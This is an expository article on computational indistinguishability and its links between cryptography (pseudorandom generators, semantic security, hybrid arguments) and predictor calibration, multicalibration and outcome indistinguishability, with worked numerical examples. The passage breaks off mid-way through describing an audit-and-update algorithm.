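# Indistinguishability to Bounded Adversaries in Calibration, Cryptography and Robustness

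## What does "indistinguishable to a bounded observer" mean?

Two sources of random data are computationally indistinguishable if any algorithm with limited computing power does at most very slightly better than chance at telling which source a sample came from. Goldwasser and Micali (1982) introduced the idea in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* to define secure encryption, and Andrew Yao generalized it the same year. Modern cryptography relies on it throughout.

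Since 2018, researchers who study prediction have built a theory on the same relation. A hospital's program may give a patient a 30% chance of surviving five years, but doctors can observe only whether the patient lives or dies. They can still compare real outcomes with outcomes simulated from the program's probabilities and ask, as cryptographers do with ciphertexts, whether any test in an agreed set can tell the two apart.

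### A guessing game between two sources

Take two sources, X and Y. A referee tosses a fair coin in secret, draws one sample from X on heads or from Y on tails, and hands the sample to a player. The player runs an algorithm D on it, which outputs 1 for "this came from X" and 0 for "this came from Y". Such an algorithm is a distinguisher, or test. Its advantage is the difference between the probabilities that it outputs 1 on the two sources:

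|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]|

Advantage ranges from 0, for a test that ignores the sample and always outputs 1, to 1, for a test that is never wrong. A player whose test has advantage a can win the game with probability 1/2 + a/2 (swapping the test's two verdicts if necessary), so an advantage of 0.02 means winning 51 games in 100 on average.

A claim that X and Y are indistinguishable must also specify a test class, which is the set of distinguishers it covers, and a tolerance ε, which is the largest advantage any of them may have. A larger class or a smaller ε makes the claim stronger. Distinguishers outside the class may still tell X and Y apart.

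### All tests, or only efficient ones

Suppose first that the class contains every possible test. The largest advantage is then the statistical distance between X and Y. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) gives this distance as half the sum of |Pr[X = v] − Pr[Y = v]| over all values v or, equivalently, as the maximum of Pr[X ∈ S] − Pr[Y ∈ S] over all sets S. The best test outputs 1 on exactly the values that are more likely under X than under Y. The distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is 0.01, so no observer, however powerful, can have an advantage greater than 0.01 on a single toss.

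For more complicated sources, the best set S may be one whose members no computer could recognise in a realistic time. Computational indistinguishability therefore considers only efficient tests. On this view randomness is relative to the observer, which Goldreich illustrates with a coin that Alice tosses and Bob tries to call. If Bob guesses before the toss, he is right half the time. He does no better while the coin is in the air, because he cannot accurately measure its motion, which already determines the result. Instruments that record the motion perfectly do not help him either, because he cannot solve the equations before the coin lands. His guess improves only if the instruments are connected to a fast enough computer. Cryptographers are interested in the case where Bob has the instruments but no computer, because he then has all the information he needs and lacks only computation.

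Two sources at a tiny statistical distance are trivially indistinguishable, since no observer can tell them apart. The useful pairs are statistically far apart, yet no efficient test separates them. A counting argument proves that such pairs exist, but at least one of the two sources may be impossible to sample efficiently. Goldreich (1990) proved in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* that such pairs exist with both sources efficiently samplable exactly when pseudorandom generators exist.

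### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient deterministic algorithm G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one.

A generator G that turns a 128-bit seed into 256 bits has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs, out of 2²⁵⁶ possible strings of that length. An observer with unlimited time can run G on every seed and output 1 if the given string turns up. This test always gives 1 on outputs of G, and it gives 1 on a truly random string with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so its advantage is almost 1. But a machine that tried 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Levin notes in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that the string cannot be random in the classical sense, but that exposing it takes an unrealistic amount of time, such as the time needed for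 an exhaustive search for the seed.

Passing every efficient test is much harder than passing a standard set of them. *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of the linear congruential generator, a classical source of random-looking numbers for simulations, which passes a variety of standard statistical tests but fails a polynomial-time test. A generator that passes every efficient test can replace true random bits in any efficient program, including programs that nobody has written yet. If some efficient program behaved noticeably differently on the generator's output than on true random bits, then running that program and looking at the result would itself be an efficient test that distinguishes them.

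Whether generators exist is an open question. Håstad and colleagues proved that they exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large random primes is a standard candidate. If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, and nobody knows whether P ≠ NP would guarantee them. Most security proofs therefore start from a hardness assumption, an unproved statement that some problem cannot be solved within a given amount of computation. The proof then converts any efficient attack on the scheme into an efficient algorithm for the problem. If the assumption turns out to be false, as some have, the proof no longer shows that the scheme is secure.

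Goldreich describes a simple construction that shows the link to hardness. Let f be a one-way function that maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings. Let b(s) be a hard-core bit for f, which is easy to compute from s but which no efficient algorithm can guess from f(s) noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Define G(s) as f(s) followed by b(s). When s is random, the first n bits of G(s) are perfectly uniform, because f only permutes the n-bit strings. The first n bits determine the last, so an unbounded observer can compute it, but an efficient observer can't tell it from a fresh coin toss. Any efficient test that separated G(s) from n + 1 random bits would yield an efficient way of guessing b(s) noticeably better than chance. G adds only one bit to the length of its seed. To get more, one outputs the last bit, uses the first n bits as a new seed, and repeats.

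The argument generalises to show that a source of bits is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient algorithm can predict the next bit from the bits so far noticeably better than chance. This connects indistinguishability with forecasting.

### Encryption in the same form

Goldwasser and Micali wanted an encryption scheme in which an attacker who knows the encryption algorithm and holds a ciphertext learns nothing about the message. This property, called semantic security, is equivalent to a statement about two sources. For any two messages of equal length, even two the attacker chose, no efficient test can tell encryptions of the first from encryptions of the second with more than a negligible advantage.

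An attacker who could tell encryptions of two messages apart would learn which message was inside. Conversely, suppose the ciphertext helps an attacker work out some fact about the message. If the attacker instead receives an encryption of a string of zeros, which has nothing to do with the message, that help disappears, and the drop in the attacker's success rate distinguishes the two kinds of ciphertext. The definition also explains the word "probabilistic" in the title of the 1982 paper. If a public-key scheme always turned the same message into the same ciphertext, the attacker could encrypt both candidate messages and compare the results with the ciphertext.

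Two people who share a secret seed s can use a pseudorandom generator G to build a cipher of this kind. The sender flips the bits of the message wherever G(s) has a 1. If G(s) were truly random, the ciphertext would be uniformly random whatever the message, and even an unbounded attacker would have advantage 0. Using G(s) instead of a truly random string changes the probability that an efficient test outputs 1 by at most ε for each of the two messages, so the test's advantage in telling their encryptions apart is at most 2ε.

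These definitions usually take the form of an attack game. Shoup (2004) describes a game between an adversary and a challenger, where security means that for every efficient adversary, the probability of some event is very close to a target, typically 0, 1/2, or the probability of an event in another game. The target is 1/2 when the adversary must guess which of two messages a ciphertext encrypts. It is 0 when the adversary must invert a one-way function, which requires finding a preimage rather than choosing between two answers.

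### From one sample to many

In the guessing game, the observer sees one sample, but attackers see many ciphertexts and auditors see many records. If efficient programs can sample from both sources, and no efficient test has an advantage above ε on one sample, then no efficient test has an advantage above kε on k independent samples. The proof is called the hybrid argument.

Let Hᵢ be a sequence whose first i entries come from X and whose other k − i entries come from Y. Then H₀ is all Y and Hₖ is all X. Suppose an efficient test D separates these two with advantage δ, and write pᵢ for the probability that D outputs 1 on Hᵢ. (If p₀ is the larger of p₀ and pₖ, swap D's verdicts.) Since

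δ = pₖ − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₖ − pₖ₋₁),

the k steps on the right have an average size of δ/k. Now build a test D′ for a single sample z. It picks i at random from 0 to k − 1, puts z in position i + 1, fills the earlier positions with fresh samples from X and the later ones with fresh samples from Y, and runs D on the result. If z came from X, D receives Hᵢ₊₁; if z came from Y, D receives Hᵢ. The advantage of D′ is therefore δ/k. No efficient test exceeds ε on one sample, so δ ≤ kε.

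D′ must efficiently generate k − 1 samples of its own, which is why the proviso about sampling is needed. Without it, the conclusion can fail completely. For any polynomially bounded k, *Computational Indistinguishability* (Goldreich and Sudan, 1998) constructs a source that no efficient algorithm can tell from uniform noise with k samples, but a simple algorithm can with k + 1. Each sample is a point on one fixed polynomial of degree k. The simple algorithm recovers the polynomial from k + 1 points and checks a property of it, but k points are too few to determine the polynomial. No efficient program generates these points, so nobody can build an efficient D′.

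The proviso matters for prediction because one of the two sources is the world, which nobody has a program to sample. The proviso is unnecessary if the test class consists of circuits of a given size, which may have any fixed data built in. One can then choose the most favourable k − 1 extra samples in advance and build them into the circuit, so the bound kε holds for any two sources.

The bound kε is often loose. Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2024), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, compare a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε. By this bound, about 1/ε tosses might be enough to tell the coins apart, but the true number is on the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that means roughly 10,000 tosses rather than 100. Other pairs come much closer to the bound. If one source emits a certain symbol with probability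 0.01 and the other never does, 100 samples from the first source will include that symbol, and so identify the source, with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### Asymptotic and concrete security

Cryptographers define "efficient" and "negligible" in two ways. In the asymptotic style, a scheme has a security parameter n, such as the length of its key, and X and Y become sequences of distributions, one for each n. An efficient algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in n. An advantage is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. These definitions work well together because a negligible advantage remains negligible after a polynomial number of repetitions, so we can ignore the factor k from the hybrid argument. The drawback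 is that a statement about all sufficiently large n implies nothing definite about the security of a 128-bit key.

The concrete style uses explicit numbers, as in "X and Y are δ-indistinguishable by circuits of size s." *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) showed that the asymptotic style can hide large differences between definitions. It compared four definitions of security against an attacker who can obtain encryptions of messages they choose. Each definition implies the others if polynomial factors are ignored, but some are stronger than others once those factors are counted.

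They also analysed ways of encrypting long messages with a block cipher, a keyed scrambling of fixed-length blocks. In counter mode with a random starting point, the advantage of an attacker who sees s blocks of n bits is at most the advantage against the cipher itself plus about s²/2ⁿ. With 128-bit blocks and 2⁴⁰ blocks of data, the added term is 2⁻⁴⁸. With the 64-bit blocks of DES, the former US standard, it reaches 1 after 2³² blocks, or about 34 gigabytes, and the bound then no longer limits the attacker's advantage. An asymptotic theorem would not distinguish between these two cases.

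Claims about predictors are concrete, with tolerances such as 0.01 that are not negligible. Marcussen and colleagues call this weak indistinguishability. The hybrid bound limits a test's advantage on many samples to ε times the number of samples. A cryptographer with ε = 2⁻⁸⁰ can therefore let an attacker see 2⁴⁰ samples and still cap the advantage at 2⁻⁴⁰. With ε = 0.01, the bound reaches 1 at 100 records and no longer rules anything out. A guarantee that no test does well on a single record is thus much weaker than it may sound to an auditor with thousands of records.

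### Predictors and the four choices

In prediction, the two sources are the world and a model of it. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) imagine a party called Nature that gives each individual x a probability p*(x) of some outcome, such as surviving five years, and then draws the outcome, 0 or 1, with that probability. Nobody sees p*, and its values could all be 0 or 1. Suppose they are, with half the population at each value, and no efficient algorithm can guess which half a person belongs to better than chance. Then an efficient observer can do no better than predict 1/2 for everyone, just as it cannot tell the output of a good pseudorandom generator from random bits. A predictor is a function p that assigns each individual a number between 0 and 1 as an estimate of p*(x). Since nobody can compare p with p*, forecasters have long compared it with outcomes.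 A predictor is calibrated if, for every value v it uses, the outcome occurs in a fraction v of the cases where it predicts v. For example, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. Calibration is a modest requirement. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out that p* is perfectly calibrated, but so is a predictor that gives everyone the population average.

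Anyone who claims that a cipher or forecast is indistinguishable from something else chooses a test class, a tolerance, a reference distribution and a level of access. The reference distribution is the real or ideal source that the audited object is supposed to match. Access is what a test may use besides the sample. An attacker on public-key encryption has the public key and can encrypt at will. An auditor of a predictor may see its recorded predictions (sample access), query it on chosen inputs (oracle access), or read its full implementation (code access). Oded Goldreich, commenting on the paper by Dwork and colleagues, observed that comparing real with simulated outcomes is by itself a special case of the ordinary cryptographic definition, and that access to the predictor extends that definition.

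Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a chosen class. It is closely tied to outcome indistinguishability, which requires that no test in a class can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the predictor's probabilities. Adversarial robustness is harder to describe in terms of indistinguishability, because an attacker alters a picture slightly until an image classifier gets it wrong, which looks more like inverting a function than judging where a sample came from.

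| Claim | Reference distribution | Test class | Access | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (semantic security) | Encryptions of any other message of the same length | All polynomial-time algorithms, or all circuits up to a stated size | The ciphertext and, in a public-key scheme, the public key; never the secret key | Negligible, or a stated number such as 2⁻⁴⁰ |
| Calibration | Real outcomes, each paired with its prediction | Functions of the prediction and the outcome alone | Recorded predictions, without the individual's features | 0 for perfect calibration, otherwise a fixed ε |
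| Multicalibration | Real outcomes, each paired with its prediction and the individual's group memberships | Functions of the prediction, the outcome and membership in a group from the chosen class | Recorded predictions and group memberships (sample access) | A fixed ε |
| Adversarial robustness | Unaltered inputs? Correct labels? | Attackers within a computing bound, if making an input counts as a test? | Queries, or code? | The attacker's highest acceptable chance of success? |

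## How are calibration and multicalibration claims about indistinguishability?

Take an individual x drawn at random from the population. The real outcome y is 1 with Nature's probability p*(x), and a simulated outcome ỹ is 1 with the predicted probability p(x). Outcome indistinguishability (OI), as Dwork and colleagues define it, compares the two. Fix a class of tests and a tolerance ε. The predictor p satisfies OI for that class if, for every test D in it,

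|Pr[D(x, y; p) = 1] − Pr[D(x, ỹ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε

Individuals come from the same population in both cases, so the test D can tell the cases apart only by the outcomes. The p after the semicolon stands for D's access to the predictor. With no access, the lowest level, D receives only x and the outcome. With sample access, it also receives the prediction p(x). Calibration and its relatives correspond to these two levels, but not to oracle or code access, which give D more information about the predictor.

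If the class contained every possible test, OI would force p to be close to p* even at the lowest level. If S is the set of people whose predictions are too low, the test "x is in S and the outcome is 1" outputs 1 more often on real data, and its advantage is the total shortfall in S. OI therefore limits the class to tests that someone could feasibly run, as cryptography does.

Dwork and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, in which a test receives an individual, the real outcome and a probability, and must tell whether the probability came from p* or p. They showed that this definition is too demanding. If Nature is deterministic, p*(x) always equals the outcome. A test that outputs 0 with probability |outcome − probability|, and otherwise 1, then always outputs 1 on p*, so p is indistinguishable from p* only if it is within ε of p* on average.

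### Calibration as equality of two distributions

Another way to restrict the tests is to give them only the prediction and the outcome, not x. Gopalan and Hu show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs (p(x), y) and (p(x), ỹ) have the same distribution.

The first entry, p(x), has the same distribution in both pairs because the individuals come from the same population. The pairs can therefore differ only in how often the outcome is 1 given the prediction. Among cases with prediction v, the simulated outcome is 1 with probability v by construction. The two distributions therefore agree if and only if the real outcome is also 1 in a fraction v of those cases, for every v, which is the definition of calibration. No test of the prediction and the outcome, however powerful, has any advantage against a perfectly calibrated predictor.

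Someone who acts on the forecasts can therefore treat them as true probabilities. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a person who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. With true probabilities, the best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. With a calibrated forecast, that policy is still the best one based on the forecast alone, and its average loss is what the forecast implies. Two calibrated forecasts can still disagree about tomorrow, one giving a 60% chance of rain and the other 30%, because each is right on average over a different set of days.

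### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Calibration over a whole population can hide large errors about part of it. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe a lender whose algorithm learns mostly about profitable customers and assigns everyone in a poorer community the same low probability of repayment. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated even within the community, but its creditworthy members cannot get loans.

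Requiring accuracy for every possible subgroup would amount to requiring p* itself, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues looked for a middle course. They imagined an auditor who, once the outcomes are known, finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked these people, or they may have been lucky. The researchers proposed holding the algorithm responsible for every set that someone could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand. The class of groups might contain every combination of four attributes, or every set that a small decision tree can pick out. Groups may overlap, and they need not involve race, sex or other sensitive attributes. The lender's shortcut fails if the class includes the creditworthy members of the poor community.

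They defined two requirements for such a class, with a tolerance α:

- **Multiaccuracy** (in their paper, "multi-accurate in expectation"): in every group S, the average prediction is within α of the average outcome.
- **Multicalibration**: in every group S, and for every value v that the predictor uses there, the outcome occurs in a fraction of cases within α of v.

The formal definition of multicalibration exempts values that a predictor uses too rarely to check. If the predictor uses k different values within a group S, a value is exempt when it covers less than a fraction α/k of S, so the exempt values together cover at most a fraction α of S. When the only group is the whole population, multicalibration reduces to ordinary calibration.

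Multiaccuracy is the much weaker of the two conditions. Suppose every person's true probability is 1/2, and a predictor assigns 0 or 1 to each person at random. Dwork and colleagues note that this predictor is multiaccurate for any class of limited complexity, since the zeros and ones balance out in every group that the class can describe. But a test that sees the predictions can distinguish simulated outcomes from real ones by outputting 1 when the outcome equals the prediction. Simulated outcomes always match and real ones match half the time, so the test's advantage is 1/2.

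### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each hold half the population, with true rates of 0.6 and 0.2, and a first predictor assigns 0.4 to everyone. It is calibrated, because the outcome occurs in 40% of the population. The test "in A and outcome 1" outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 on real data and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on simulated data. The test's advantage is 0.10, so the predictor is not multiaccurate.

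A second predictor correctly assigns 0.2 to everyone in B. In A it assigns 0.8 to one half and 0.4 to the other, although the true rate is 0.6 in both halves. The average prediction in A is now 0.6, so the test "in A and outcome 1" has no advantage. A test that also receives the predictions can separate the two halves. "In A, prediction 0.8 and outcome 1" has probability 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 on real data and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 on simulated data, which gives an advantage of 0.05. The error in the other half has the same size and the opposite sign, so the errors cancel in the average.

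The first predictor is calibrated but not multiaccurate, and the second is multiaccurate but not calibrated. A predictor can have both properties and still not be multicalibrated. Suppose A is unchanged, with predictions of 0.8 and 0.4 and a true rate of 0.6 throughout, but half of B now has a true rate of 1 and a prediction of 0.8, and the other half has a true rate of 0.2 and a prediction of 0.4. The average prediction is now correct in both A and B. Among everyone with prediction 0.8, the true rates of 0.6 and 1 average to 0.8, and among everyone with prediction 0.4, the rates of 0.6 and 0.2 average to 0.4. The predictor is therefore calibrated overall and multiaccurate, yet within each group every prediction is off by 0.2. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) treats this combination, calibrated multiaccuracy, as a separate notion between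 multiaccuracy and multicalibration.

The table gives the largest advantage any test can reach against each predictor, depending on what the test receives. Some of these advantages are larger than those of the single tests above because a test can combine the errors in several parts of the population.

| Predictor | Prediction and outcome (calibration) | Group and outcome (multiaccuracy) | Group, prediction and outcome (multicalibration) |
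|---|---|---|---|
| First: 0.4 for everyone | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second: 0.8 and 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Third: 0.8 and 0.4 in both groups | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Giving a test the prediction as an input helps only because the class of tests is limited. If some test in the class could compute from a person's features which half of A they belong to, it would not need the prediction. But a predictor may sort people by a rule too complicated for any test in the class to compute, and then the prediction adds new information.

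### From groups to tests and back

Dwork and colleagues proved that these correspondences hold in general. Multiaccuracy is equivalent to OI with no access, and multicalibration to OI with sample access, if one chooses the groups to fit the tests or the tests to fit the groups.

To get from groups to tests, assign to each group S the test that outputs 1 when x is in S and the outcome is 1. The calculation in the example then gives

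advantage = Pr[x ∈ S] × |average outcome in S − average prediction in S|

If every group makes up at least a fraction γ of the population and no such test has an advantage above αγ, the predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance α.

Any deterministic test D that receives x and the outcome defines two groups. S₁ is the set of people for whom D outputs 1 if their outcome is 1, and S₀ is the set for whom D outputs 1 if their outcome is 0. D therefore outputs 1 exactly when x is in S₁ and the outcome is 1, or x is in S₀ and the outcome is 0. Replacing real data with simulated data changes the probability of each of these events by at most the multiaccuracy error on the corresponding group. If that error is at most ε/2 on both groups, D's advantage is at most ε.

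The argument for multicalibration is the same but uses smaller sets. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) describes multicalibration as multiaccuracy on each level set of the predictor, which is the set of all people with the same prediction. The matching tests check whether x is in S, the prediction is v and the outcome is 1. In the other direction, a test that receives the prediction yields one group for each combination of outcome and predicted value.

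If a small circuit can decide who belongs to a group, a circuit of nearly the same size can run the corresponding distinguisher, and the reverse also holds. An auditor who works with groups and a cryptographer who works with distinguishers can therefore use the same class.

Guaranteeing multicalibration through OI requires a much smaller tolerance. For a predictor rounded to m values, Dwork and colleagues need an OI tolerance ε of α²γ/m to guarantee multicalibration with tolerance α, where γ is the minimum share of the population in each group. If α = 0.05, each group holds at least 5% of the population, and there are 20 predicted values, then the smallest set that the definition covers has 0.05 × 0.05/20 of the population, or one person in 8,000. An error of 0.05 on that set gives a test an advantage of only one in 160,000, so ε has to be that small. In the other direction, from multicalibration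 to OI, the tolerance loosens by only a factor of four.

The gap arises because a test's advantage weights a group's error by the group's size, whereas multicalibration applies the same error bound α to every group. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and its predictions are wrong by 0.5. The matching test has an advantage of 0.005, so the predictor satisfies OI with ε = 0.01. Protecting small groups therefore requires setting ε according to their size or testing them separately.

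Dwork and colleagues defend the equal tolerance with another example. If the definition weighted errors by the size of each set, a predictor could assign people at random to 1/α different values. Each value would then cover only about a fraction α of the population, and no error on such a small set could violate the definition.

Balance, another fairness criterion, does not have this form. It requires that people with the same outcome receive the same average prediction, regardless of group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another on each of ten days. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city, but they violate balance because dry days had a forecast of 80% in the first city and 20% in the second. Even p* can fail a balance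 requirement, though it always satisfies OI because outcomes simulated from p* have exactly the same distribution as real ones.

### Measuring approximate calibration

No real predictor is perfectly calibrated, so practitioners need to measure how far a predictor is from calibration. The obvious measure is the largest advantage of any test in some class, and the choice of class matters a great deal.

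Write v for the prediction. A test of v and the outcome is a function f(v, y), and since y is either 0 or 1, one can always write it as w(v)·y + u(v), with w(v) = f(v, 1) − f(v, 0). The term u(v) ignores the outcome, so it has the same average on real and simulated data and cancels. What remains is the average of w(v)(y − v). For a family W of weight functions with values between −1 and 1, the weighted calibration error is

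CE_W = max over w in W of |E[w(p(x)) · (y − p(x))]|

The simulated outcomes have dropped out, so an auditor can compute the error from recorded predictions and real outcomes alone.

If W contains every such function, the result is the expected calibration error (ECE), the most widely used measure. The best choice of w is +1 where outcomes occur more often than predicted and −1 where they occur less often, so ECE is the average gap between the prediction and the actual frequency of the outcome at that prediction. It also equals the statistical distance between the pairs (p(x), y) and (p(x), ỹ), which is the greatest advantage an unbounded observer could have. In the example, the second predictor is off by 0.2 on half the population and its ECE is 0.10, as in the table.

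ECE has two serious defects. The first is that nobody can estimate it reliably without strong assumptions about the predictor. If a predictor gives nearly everyone a slightly different number, an auditor sees one outcome for each number, and a single outcome is almost no evidence about a frequency. According to Gopalan and Hu, the number of samples needed can be on the order of the square root of the number of possible individuals. When predictions can take any value between 0 and 1, no finite number of samples is enough.

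The other defect is instability. Suppose half of all days are type a, which are always dry, and half are type b, which are always wet. A forecast of 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of 0. Changing the forecast to 0.499 on type a days and 0.501 on type b days brings it slightly closer to the truth every day, but raises its ECE to 0.499, because it never rains on days with a forecast of 0.499 and always rains on days with a forecast of 0.501.

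Practitioners usually sort predictions into buckets, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average prediction with the average outcome in each. Gopalan and Hu point out that in an example like this one, the bucketed error swings between 0 and nearly 1/2 depending on whether the number of buckets is odd or even. With an odd number, both forecasts fall into the middle bucket, while with an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates them. One fix is to add the width of the widest bucket to the error. This prevents an auditor from getting a good score just by using wide buckets, and makes scores from different bucketings comparable.

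Another fix is to limit the tests. Smooth calibration error allows only weight functions whose value changes by no more than the prediction does, so a change of 0.002 in the prediction can change the weight by at most 0.002. This rule excludes the function that detects the rain forecast's miscalibration, because that function jumps from −1 to +1 at 0.5. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* suggests that smooth weights can arise naturally from tests that receive only a noisy estimate of the prediction. The average output of such a test tends to vary smoothly with the prediction, even if its individual outputs do not.

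A third class, between these two, contains the weights that equal 1 on some interval of predictions and 0 elsewhere. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that auditors can efficiently estimate both the interval measure and the smooth measure. The three measures behave differently in the rain example.

| Measure | Weight functions allowed | Error of 0.5 every day | Error of 0.499 and 0.501 | Can finite samples suffice? |
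|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | All, with values from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.499 | Not in general |
| Interval-restricted error | 1 on an interval, 0 elsewhere | 0 | About 0.25 | Yes |
| Smooth calibration error | Those that change no faster than the prediction | 0 | About 0.0005 | Yes |

Smooth calibration error also approximates how much one would have to change a predictor's predictions, on average, to make it perfectly calibrated, which is probably what many people mean by how close a predictor is to calibrated. Recorded predictions and outcomes do not determine this distance exactly. Suppose a predictor assigns 0.4 to half the population and 0.6 to the other half, and the outcome occurs half the time in both. If everyone's true probability is 0.5, the nearest calibrated predictor assigns 0.5 to everyone, at a distance of 0.1. Suppose instead that a sixth of the people with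 prediction 0.4 are certain to have the outcome and the rest have a true probability of 0.4, while a sixth of those with prediction 0.6 are certain not to have it and the rest have a true probability of 0.6. Then changing the predictions for those two sixths to 0.5 is enough, and the distance is about 0.017. The records look the same in both cases. The smaller distance here is roughly the square of the larger, and Gopalan and Hu show that, up to a constant factor, it can never be smaller than that.

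### Why no measure does everything

Gopalan and Hu list four properties that a measure of calibration error should have. A low error should preserve the benefits of perfect calibration, including safe decisions. Auditors should be able to estimate the error efficiently. A tiny change in the predictions should not change the error much. The measure should also extend to outcomes with more than two values without losing these properties. Expected calibration error (ECE) has only the first property. Smooth calibration error has the first three, though its guarantee for decisions is weaker. No known measure has all four.

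Part of the difficulty is that decisions have thresholds. Someone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 10% may leave it at home at 9.9%, so a measure that protects everyone who decides this way has to allow tests that jump, and those tests make the measure unstable. An example is calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024. It is the most that anyone, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, can lose by trusting the predictions instead of first recoding them in the best way. Suppose it rains on half of all days. If the forecast is always 0.5, no recoding helps. If it is 0.499 on dry days and 0.501 on wet days, the person with the umbrella could read the first as "dry" and the second as "wet", leave the umbrella at home on dry days, and gain 0.05 a day on average. Changing the forecast by 0.001 has therefore raised the loss from 0 to at least 0.05.

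This loss lies between the square of ECE and twice ECE, so it is as hard to estimate as ECE. Gopalan and colleagues asked which restrictions on the recoding would make it tractable. It doesn't help to allow only recodings that change no faster than the prediction, even though the same restriction on weight functions makes smooth calibration error easy to estimate. It does help to allow only recodings that preserve the order of the predictions, and several standard methods for recalibrating predictors already use such recodings. A smooth calibration error of ε gives some protection to people who add a little noise to the predictions before acting on them, but it limits their loss only to the order of √ε, which is around 0.1 for ε = 0.01.

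The choice of measure also affects which theorems hold. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that multicalibration takes more data than omniprediction, which guarantees that one predictor works well for many loss functions. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that the proof depends on measuring calibration by ECE. With a weaker measure based on thresholds, calibration and multiaccuracy together give omniprediction from an optimal number of samples. A claim that calibration takes a lot of data, or that a given predictor lacks it, therefore means little unless it specifies the tests used to measure calibration.

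### Outcomes with more than two values

The definition of OI applies almost unchanged to outcomes other than yes or no. A predictor that gives each patient a full probability distribution over survival times still defines a simulator, and we can still use tests to try to tell simulated survival times from real ones. The equivalence with multicalibration is harder to extend. With a yes-or-no outcome, a single number describes the whole distribution, and averaging that number over a group gives the group's rate. Richer outcomes need more numbers, and averaging some of these over a group does not give the corresponding value for the group.

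*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies predictors that specify either the full distribution or only some statistics of it, such as the mean and variance. It finds that the equivalence between indistinguishability and multicalibration is subtler here than in the binary case. To see why, suppose half of a group is certain to score 0 and the other half 10. The correct variance for each person is 0, but the variance of the scores in the group is 25, so an auditor who compared the two would reject a perfect predictor. The comparison makes sense only among people with the same predicted mean, so methods for calibrating variances also group people by predicted mean.

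For outcomes with k categories, the prediction becomes a list of k probabilities, and the outcome becomes a list with a 1 for the category that occurred and 0 elsewhere. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) uses the corresponding form of weighted calibration, in which the weight function also returns a list. The error is the average of ⟨w(p(x)), y − p(x)⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. The formula is the same as before, but the error is harder to estimate, because smooth functions of a thousand numbers can vary in far too many ways to be learned from data as easily as smooth functions of one number. Gopalan and Hu mention low-degree polynomials as one family of weight functions that remains efficient with many categories.

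A similar method works for numerical outcomes. If a test depends on the square of the outcome y, we can record each outcome as the pair (y, y²), which makes the test linear in the pair. *Defensive Generation* (2026) builds on earlier work that uses such expansions to turn OI for complicated outcomes and non-linear tests into a higher-dimensional multicalibration problem.

A learning algorithm can also search for the test. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) trains a distinguisher on data held back from the classifier, including data with more than two categories. It measures how well the distinguisher's scores rank real cases against simulated ones. The usual summary is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen simulated one. A value near 0.5 means this distinguisher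 has found no difference, although another might. Gopalan and Hu's open problems include finding an efficient and meaningful definition of calibration for generative models, whose output may be a whole paragraph.

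## How is a predictor made to pass every test in a class?

One method that works for any class of tests is to find a test in the class that distinguishes real outcomes from simulated ones, use it to correct the predictor, and repeat until no such test remains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues used this method for multicalibration, and Dwork and colleagues extended it to outcome indistinguishability (OI) in general.

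### Audit and update

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with any predictor p, such as one that assigns 1/2 to everyone.
2. For each test D in the class, estimate the signed advantage Δ, which is the probability that D outputs 1 on real data minus the probability that it outputs 1 on simulated data.
3. If every Δ lies between −ε and ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, choose a test with a larger advantage and compute δ(x) = D(x, 1) − D(x, 0) for each individual. This is 1 if D outputs 1 only when the outcome is 1, −1 if D outputs 1 only when the outcome is 0, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference.
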